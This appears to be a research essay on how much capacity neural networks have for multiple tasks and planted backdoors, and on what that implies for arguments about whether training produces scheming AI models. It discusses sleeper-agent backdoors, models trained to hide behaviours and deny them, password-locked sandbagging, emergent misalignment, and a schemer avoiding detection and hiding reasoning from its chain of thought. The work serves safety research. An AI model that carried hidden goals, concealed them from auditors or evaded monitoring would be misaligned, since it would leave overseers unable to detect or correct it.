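The hidden task works only if someone shuffles the weights before running the network. Because no input can activate it, it is not a backdoor in the usual sense. The experiments show that one set of weights can hold several skills, but not that a network can switch between them by itself.

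### Fifty tasks with random keys

Two earlier methods store several tasks openly. They come from research on continual learning, in which a network learns tasks one after another and tends to forget the old ones. Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), in *Superposition of many models into one*, gave each task a random key, a list of +1s and −1s. For one neuron, let w₁ to w_K be the lists of weights that K tasks need, and c₁ to c_K their keys. The network stores a single list,

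w = w₁⊙c₁ + w₂⊙c₂ + ... + w_K⊙c_K,

where ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. To perform task 1, the user multiplies w by c₁. Every entry of c₁⊙c₁ is 1, so the result is w₁ plus the other tasks' weights with random signs. Those signs make the other tasks' contributions to the output mostly cancel out. The variance of the remaining noise grows in proportion to (K − 1)/M, where M is the number of inputs to the layer. With fifty tasks, that ratio is 0.38 for 128 inputs and 0.02 for 2,048.

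The test used handwritten digits with their pixels scrambled in a different fixed way for each task. After fifty tasks, accuracy on the last ten averaged 97.6% with keys and 61.8% without. When the hidden layers were 2,048 neurons wide, accuracy on the first task hardly changed while the network learned the other 49. Narrower networks lost more accuracy, as the formula predicts.

Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Supermasks in Superposition*, continued the test to 250 tasks, using random rotations as keys because they had worked best for Cheung and colleagues. They also tested their own method, which uses masks. The results, in percent, were:

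| Tasks learned | Keys, small network | Keys, larger network | Masks, small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94.8 | 97.2 | 93.7 |
| 50 | 83.6 | 94.7 | 93.7 |
| 100 | 64.6 | 87.8 | 93.7 |
| 250 | 36.7 | 61.1 | 93.6 |

Separate networks scored about 95% at the small size and 96.7% at the larger one. With a tolerance of two points, the small network with keys saturates somewhere between 10 and 50 tasks, and the larger one between 50 and 100. Every task had the same amount of training, so a shortage of examples can't explain the decline. But the network was trained on the tasks one after another, each only once, and it might hold more if it were trained on them all together.

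The larger network has about seven times as many weights as the small one, but held only about 2.4 times as many tasks at the same accuracy. The small network was 84% accurate at 50 tasks, and the larger network fell to 84% at about 120.

### Masks that do the learning

The mask method shows almost no decline because it stores what it learns outside the network. The network's weights are random and never change. For each task, training selects which connections to keep and saves the selection as a mask. Wortsman and colleagues stored 2,500 scrambled-digit tasks this way with 93.45% accuracy, compared with 94.71% for separately trained networks.

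The user doesn't have to say which task a picture belongs to. The method blends all the masks, runs the picture through the network, and calculates which mask would most increase the network's confidence in its output. One calculation was usually enough to find the right mask among the 2,500.

However, the number of tasks is a poor measure of the network's capacity, because each new task adds its own mask of learned parameters. A mask has one bit for each connection, so 2,500 masks contain up to 2,500 bits per connection. Tan and colleagues measured at most about four bits of storage per parameter in language models.

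Cheung and colleagues' keys also take up space, but they are random and contain no information about the task. One version needs only one extra number per task. The random rotations need about as many numbers as a separate network would, although a program could regenerate them from a short seed. The decline in the table is therefore a better guide than the 2,500 masks to how many tasks one set of weights can hold.

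The fifty tasks with keys are similar to each other. They all involve classifying the same ten digits, and a network that can solve one could solve any other if its first layer put the pixels back in order. Cheung and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 with keys on more varied tasks, first CIFAR-10 and then four sets of ten classes from CIFAR-100, and it lost very little accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### When the network has to choose

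The network itself recognises a backdoor's trigger, so the backdoor needs no outside key. A network that holds several complete skills this way must also keep the unused ones from interfering with the one in use.

*Circuits in Superposition 2*, a theoretical post on the Alignment Forum, estimates how many small networks can fit inside a large one under this condition. Suppose the large network has D neurons per layer, each small network has d, and only a few small networks are active at a time. The number that fit then grows roughly as

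D² / d².

A layer of the large network has D² weights and a layer of a small one has d², and the small networks together can't have more weights than the large one. Storing features without computing anything from them takes far fewer weights, and the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with D.

A follow-up post, *Rotations in Superposition*, tests the construction with weights set by hand. Each small network rotates a pair of numbers by its own fixed angle in each of six layers, but only if an on-switch is set. With D = 1,000 and d = 4, the formula gives 62,500 small networks, ignoring constant factors. In practice, fitting even about 500 was hard. If each small network had its own neurons, 250 would fit, so sharing neurons only about doubled the number.

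The main problem was that signals from active networks leaked into inactive ones and could switch them on, and the resulting noise spread through the later layers. Training might find a better arrangement than this general-purpose construction, and the formula describes very wide networks. Still, the test gives a reason not to assume that a network can hold as many skills as it can recognise triggers.

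### Language models with hidden behaviours

Most language models built to study complex hidden behaviours have only one such behaviour each. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

Installing even one such behaviour can be difficult. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. Only seven passed, and crowding can't explain the six failures because each model had just one behaviour to learn.

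*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes 56 models that each combine one harmful behaviour with several distracting quirks. The researchers built them to train a tool that gets a model to describe its own hidden behaviours. The results concern what models report about themselves, so they don't show whether the quirks interfere with each other.

A model with 52 related behaviours comes closer to a test of capacity. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents about reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models have 52 odd preferences, such as chocolate in every recipe and unnecessary decimal places in numbers. The researchers then rewarded the model for answers that catered to these preferences,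 and finally trained it to conceal what it was doing.

Many of these behaviours resemble backdoors whose trigger is a topic, but they are not independent. Sheshadri and colleagues left some of the preferences out of the second stage of training, so the model had read about them but never practised them. The second stage made the model cater more to both the five practised and the five unpractised preferences they tested. The model had apparently learned a general aim of scoring well with reward models, along with a list of what they reward. One internal feature was also active during several unrelated behaviours, including recommending films and encouraging people to vote.

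The behavioural test covered only ten of the 52 preferences, so it can't establish how many the model learned to act on. Two other methods found traces of more. *Diff Mining* (2026) looked for words that the training had made more probable and found some related to at least a third of the 52. The model reported 16 with Shenoy and colleagues' tool, compared with two without it. Either method could miss learned behaviours. None of these tests measures the effect on ordinary benchmarks, so 52 can't be treated as a saturation point.

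The eight backdoors that Bouger and colleagues put into single models remain the best test of separately triggered behaviours. Those behaviours are simple, though, and their effect on benchmark scores is unclear. None of these models has been given several unrelated complex behaviours and tested for how much each one reduces performance.

### Reusing features the network already has

A new task takes less storage and training if it can build on earlier ones. Wortsman and colleagues tested this by splitting CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes each. They started each new mask either from random values or from the average of the earlier masks. Starting from the average gave 90.1% accuracy with 1.0 megabytes of masks, compared with 89.6% and 2.5 megabytes for random values. It also gave better results with about half the training.

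They also tried reusing features without masks, by training a network on the first task, freezing it, and giving each later task only a new final layer. This took about 9 kilobytes per task, compared with 124 for the most accurate masks, but accuracy was only 70.6%. A final layer on random features reached 50%, and separate networks reached 91.6%. The first task's features therefore helped with the other tasks, but not as much as features learned for each task.

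A large language model has a much broader stock of features, so many hidden behaviours may need little more than a condition for using them. Shenoy and colleagues trained 28 models to hide abilities, including some that answer mathematics questions correctly only when the prompt contains a password. Such a model doesn't need a second mathematical ability. It needs to recognise the password and to give wrong answers without it. (A scheming model, which conceals its real aims, could presumably use its ordinary skills in the same way.)

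The size of the training change gives a rough upper limit on what such behaviours cost. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues installed each behaviour with a rank-64 adapter, which restricts the change to a weight matrix to 64 independent directions. For a square matrix 8,192 numbers wide, the change has

64 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 1,048,576

adjustable numbers, or 1.6% of the 67 million in the matrix. The behaviour itself may need far fewer. By contrast, a hidden skill that depended on 100 million bits of new facts would need about 50 million parameters at the two bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured.

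Behaviours that reuse the same abilities may be harder to keep separate. In Bouger and colleagues' Llama 3.1 model, the language and letter-case backdoors interfered with each other, but the two backdoors that print a fixed sentence still worked almost every time after any of the other six was removed. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others, so even these two were not fully independent. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed sentences may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism, which removing the other backdoors does not change enough to disable.

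## What the counts imply about hidden policies

Hidden behaviours that reuse a model's existing skills take up little room, and the same could be true of hidden aims. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) defines a schemer as a model that understands its training process and performs well in training to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 25% that standard training methods would produce a schemer, given a model that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than a human. One reason Carlsmith gives why training might not produce schemers is that scheming uses resources.

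### The cost argument

The argument from cost has three premises:

1. A schemer spends resources on its hidden aims that an equally capable model without such aims would not need.
2. The schemer could have used those resources to do better at its task.
3. Training is sensitive enough to pick up the difference.

If all three premises are true, training selects against scheming. Backdoor counts test the second premise for one resource, parameters. A network with spare parameters can hold a hidden policy without using any that its task needs.

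Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, rejects the first premise for parameters. Hubinger treats a model as knowledge about the world, a procedure for pursuing goals, and a goal. Any model that does well at demanding training tasks needs the same knowledge and procedure, so only the goal differs. A model whose goal is exactly what its developers want has to store that goal, which may be complicated. A schemer can store any simple long-term goal, such as owning gold coins, and use its knowledge to work out what the developers want when needed. That takes extra computation but no extra parameters, and the schemer may even need fewer.

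Carlsmith thinks a schemer saves very few parameters. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters devotes 1% of them to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, or 0.0001% of the model. A schemer still needs the concept of honesty to act honest, so it can save only the parameters used to single out that concept as a goal. Singling out one of 2^50 concepts takes 50 bits, or 50 parameters at one bit per parameter. Carlsmith also points out that a schemer's extra reasoning may need parameters of its own, in which case the first premise could be true after all.

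### Parameters, computation and written reasoning

Scheming could require extra parameters, computation on each input, or space in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Backdoor counts are evidence only about parameters, because a network with more backdoors has to store more but doesn't have to compute for longer. A network of a given design does the same number of multiplications on an input whether it holds one backdoor or a thousand, and it can check for all the triggers in parallel.

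A network can also produce a stored label or token without working through intermediate conclusions, either internally or in writing. So a network with room for a million backdoors could still lose accuracy if it had to reason about a hidden aim while doing its task.

### Room for a policy does not create one

These counts include only backdoors that someone planted. A ResNet-18 can hold 1,000 backdoors triggered by random patches with different targets, but one trained on clean photographs does not contain them. Spare capacity gives a network room for a hidden policy, but something else has to push training towards one.

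Carlsmith's main candidate reason to expect scheming is that many different goals would motivate it. Power helps with almost any long-term goal, whereas the goals that lead to good performance without scheming are much more specific. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject inferring scheming from the number of possible goals.

The number of policies that fit the training data is a poor guide to which one training will find. For example, if a two-class classifier can hold 1,000 backdoors with freely chosen targets, there are 2^1000 ways to label the triggered inputs without affecting ordinary performance, and only one of them is right for every trigger. If training picked one at random, about half of the triggered inputs would be misclassified. In practice, most triggers have little effect on a network that never saw poisoned examples.

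A conditional policy can still arise without anyone planting it. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models in which this wider misbehaviour appears only in certain contexts, much like a backdoor learned by accident from the training data. The harmful examples supplied the misbehaviour, so these models show only that training can add the hidden condition by itself, which is part of what a schemer needs.

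### Why a policy may cost more than a stored response

A schemer would have to act on something like "a real chance to escape human control", which no fixed phrase marks, whereas a fingerprint responds to one fixed prompt. Carlsmith describes three kinds of reasoning a schemer might need. It would have to conclude that doing well in training serves its aims, and check whether an apparent opportunity is real or a trap set by its developers. If it works against its developers while still under their control, for example by inserting flaws into code, it would also have to avoid getting caught and keep its cover stories consistent.

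Carlsmith expects the conclusion about training to be fairly easy to reach and the other two tasks to be harder. He compares the situation to that of someone planning a crime in a heavily monitored state where the police keep staging fake opportunities.

If a network needed separate machinery for all this, few such policies would fit. A ResNet-50 that could not share features between image tasks had room for only two or three of them at a tolerance of one percentage point.

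### Why a policy may cost less

A hidden policy might only have to redirect abilities that the model already has, such as planning. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) showed that such a change can be small. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on harmful advice with a single rank-one adapter, and the model began to give harmful answers to unrelated, innocent questions.

By the same formula as for rank-64 adapters, which *How Low Can You Go* (2026) also uses, a rank-one adapter has one trainable number for each input and each output of the matrix it changes. The largest matrices in each layer of this Qwen model measure 5,120 by 13,824, so the adapter has at most

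5,120 + 13,824 = 18,944

numbers. The model has about 14.7 billion parameters, which makes the adapter's share 0.00013%, or one in about 780,000. Even with a rank-one adapter on every attention and feed-forward matrix of a larger Qwen model, the share is below 0.03%, according to *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025).

So few numbers could hardly encode a new character from scratch. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) suggests that such training moves the model's internal activity along a direction that activates patterns of behaviour already present in the weights. In support, it cites experiments in which adding the direction to a model's activity caused misbehaviour and subtracting it suppressed the misbehaviour.

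Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the rank-one experiment with risky financial advice and got the same broad effect, but found that the results depend on superficial features of the data. Forty examples of good advice seemed to cure the model and protect it against further bad advice when the good answers were longer than the bad ones. Once the lengths were similar, bad advice could misalign the model again.

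A tight limit on what training can change may even favour the broad effect. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on code with unmentioned security flaws. With a rank-32 adapter, 3.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when training could change every parameter. They explain that switching on a misaligned character the model already contains is an easy way to fit the data, and that training with fewer limits can fit the data without it.

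If this explanation is right, a shortage of capacity can push training towards a harmful policy, whereas the argument from limited capacity predicts that it would push training away from one. The pattern does not hold for all data, though. Training on bad medical advice made about 19% of the same model's answers misaligned even when the training could change every parameter.

These changes affect a model's behavior everywhere, whereas a hidden policy takes effect only under certain conditions. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, produced a conditional policy with a single vector. They wanted Gemma 3 12B to choose risky options when the prompt contained a trigger and safe options otherwise. Without changing the weights, they added the same vector of 3,840 numbers to the model's internal activity at the end of every prompt,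 with or without the trigger. The model chose correctly on nearly all new examples of the kind used in training. They tentatively suggest that the vector makes the policy conditional by causing the model's existing attention heads to detect the trigger.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, can also improve a model substantially by training very few numbers. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91% by training 13 numbers. At 16 bits each, these hold 208 bits, about as much as the targets of twelve random-response fingerprints. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions raised accuracy only to 83%. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get close to their best performance. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct presumably had most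 of the mathematical ability already, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen models may have been trained on similar problems.

Some backdoors reuse only part of the model's existing computation. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces a trigger that switches a model's output to French. Attention heads in the early layers combine the trigger words into a signal, which passes through the middle layers along a direction unrelated to the one that normally marks the language. The signal doesn't use the model's ordinary mechanism for French until the final layer. Such a backdoor probably needs some parameters to carry the signal along this separate direction.

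Backdoors can share these parts, and they seem to share more in larger models. The overlaps reported in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* imply that the French and German triggers shared three of their ten most important attention heads in a model with one billion parameters, five in one with eight billion and six in one with 24 billion. A second policy may therefore need fewer new parts than the first, but the two will be less independent.

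### What one hidden policy does to benchmark scores

The best-known models with a planted hidden policy come from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). Some wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that such policies could survive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the policy instead of removing it.

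The policies had no consistent effect on the models' ability. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reports that scores on three benchmarks shifted by 1% to 6%, some up and some down. If the policies had displaced something the models needed, the scores should mostly have fallen. Shifts of this size could still hide a drop of a fraction of a percent, which might matter over a long training run.

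Later models provide less evidence than their number suggests, because researchers often measured only whether the behaviour was present. Wang, Bau and Wallace compare eleven earlier studies of such models, and only four of those studies clearly report a test of general knowledge.

They also trained new models to test how much the training method matters. Each was a version of Llama 3.1 8B with one bias in answering medical questions, such as recommending aggressive treatment when the patient is young. They counted a bias as installed only if the model showed it often when the patient had the relevant feature and rarely otherwise. Some models learned by imitating biased answers, and others by comparing a biased answer with an unbiased one. Both methods installed the biases, but the comparison method preserved 10 to 17 percentage points more of the original model's medical accuracy than imitation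 did.

The policy can't account for most of that difference, since it was the same. Moving the weights part of the way back towards the original model, as Nasery and colleagues did with fingerprints, reduced the damage further. In one model with the age bias, this raised medical accuracy from 82% to as much as 97% of the original. The bias was just as strong with 80% of the change kept, but too weak to count at 60% or less. Some loss of accuracy may therefore be unavoidable with this method, but the loss from a single training run can be much larger than the unavoidable part.

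### Do heavily trained models have less room?

Developers now train many models on far more text per parameter than they used to, which could use up spare capacity. At two bits per parameter, the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 can store 16 billion bits. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so it would be nearly full if it had kept one bit for every thousand tokens.

A model at full capacity could still learn a hidden policy by losing some of what it had stored. A policy that needed a million bits would displace about 0.006% of that information, and training would tend to discard whatever was least useful. The policy would then reduce the model's performance, as the second premise requires, but perhaps by too little for training to detect.

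Some evidence suggests that long training makes models harder to change. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that versions of OLMo-1B trained on more than 2.5 trillion tokens did worse after fine-tuning than versions trained on less. OLMo-7B showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may still decline with more training, because 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter for OLMo-7B, while OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2,500. OLMo-1B may have declined because its parameters became more sensitive, so that the same fine-tuning did more damage, and not because it had run out of capacity.

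The fingerprint experiments suggest the opposite. The eight-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, yet it held 24,576 fingerprints without a significant loss in performance. The one-billion-parameter version was trained on more than 7,000 tokens per parameter, well beyond the point where OLMo-1B declined, and its scores fell only slightly with 8,192 fingerprints. But these fingerprints amount to only about 39,000 and 13,000 bits, so the results don't rule out that the models lack room for something larger. A direct test would be to add increasing numbers of the same backdoors to copies of one model saved at different stages of its training.

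### Costs at run time

A hidden policy that reuses existing abilities needs so few extra parameters that parameter use is a weak argument against it, even in a nearly full model. Computation is a more serious obstacle. Carlsmith imagines a model that can take at most 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If it needs ten steps to decide to do well in training, and can't start the task before then, the decision uses 0.1% of its computation. This is a thousand times the 0.0001% of parameters that a simpler goal might save, so Carlsmith guesses that scheming uses more resources than it saves. The comparison assumes that a given percentage of computation matters about as much as the same percentage of parameters, and Carlsmith calls it "very initial and hazy".

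A model could avoid repeating the decision by storing it. This would use parameters instead of computation, and based on the fingerprint counts, a stored conclusion probably takes few parameters. But Carlsmith notes that training might then keep the conclusion "do well in training" and remove the aim that led to it. Checking whether an opportunity is real would be harder to store, because each situation is different.

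Training may also fail to select against a 0.1% disadvantage. Carlsmith calls the looseness of this selection "slack", and thinks larger influences, such as how early developers stop training, could easily outweigh differences this small.

Developers could try to penalize extra computation. Hubinger doubts that this would be practical, because models that can compute more tend to perform better. He cites a translation experiment in which models just large enough to fit their training data exactly did worst on new text. The experiment varied the models' size, so it also gives developers a reason to build models with more parameters than they need to fit the data. However, large language models do not usually fit their training data exactly, so the result may not apply to them. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a reply to Hubinger, argues that favoring solutions that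 are both fast and simple would work against deception.

Developers can also apply training pressure to a model's written reasoning. Hubinger suggests that a model trained to keep its reasoning short might not scheme on easy inputs, where thinking about a hidden aim would only add length. On hard inputs that require long reasoning anyway, scheming might still be the easiest way to reach a good answer.

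A model may also pursue a hidden goal without writing about it, but then it has to do the computation internally. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a model's accuracy at multiplication fell from 69.4% to 52.1% when it also pursued a hidden goal. When the hidden goal required harder arithmetic, the model did not pursue it at all. Multiplication was already difficult for this model, so the loss might be smaller on an easier task.
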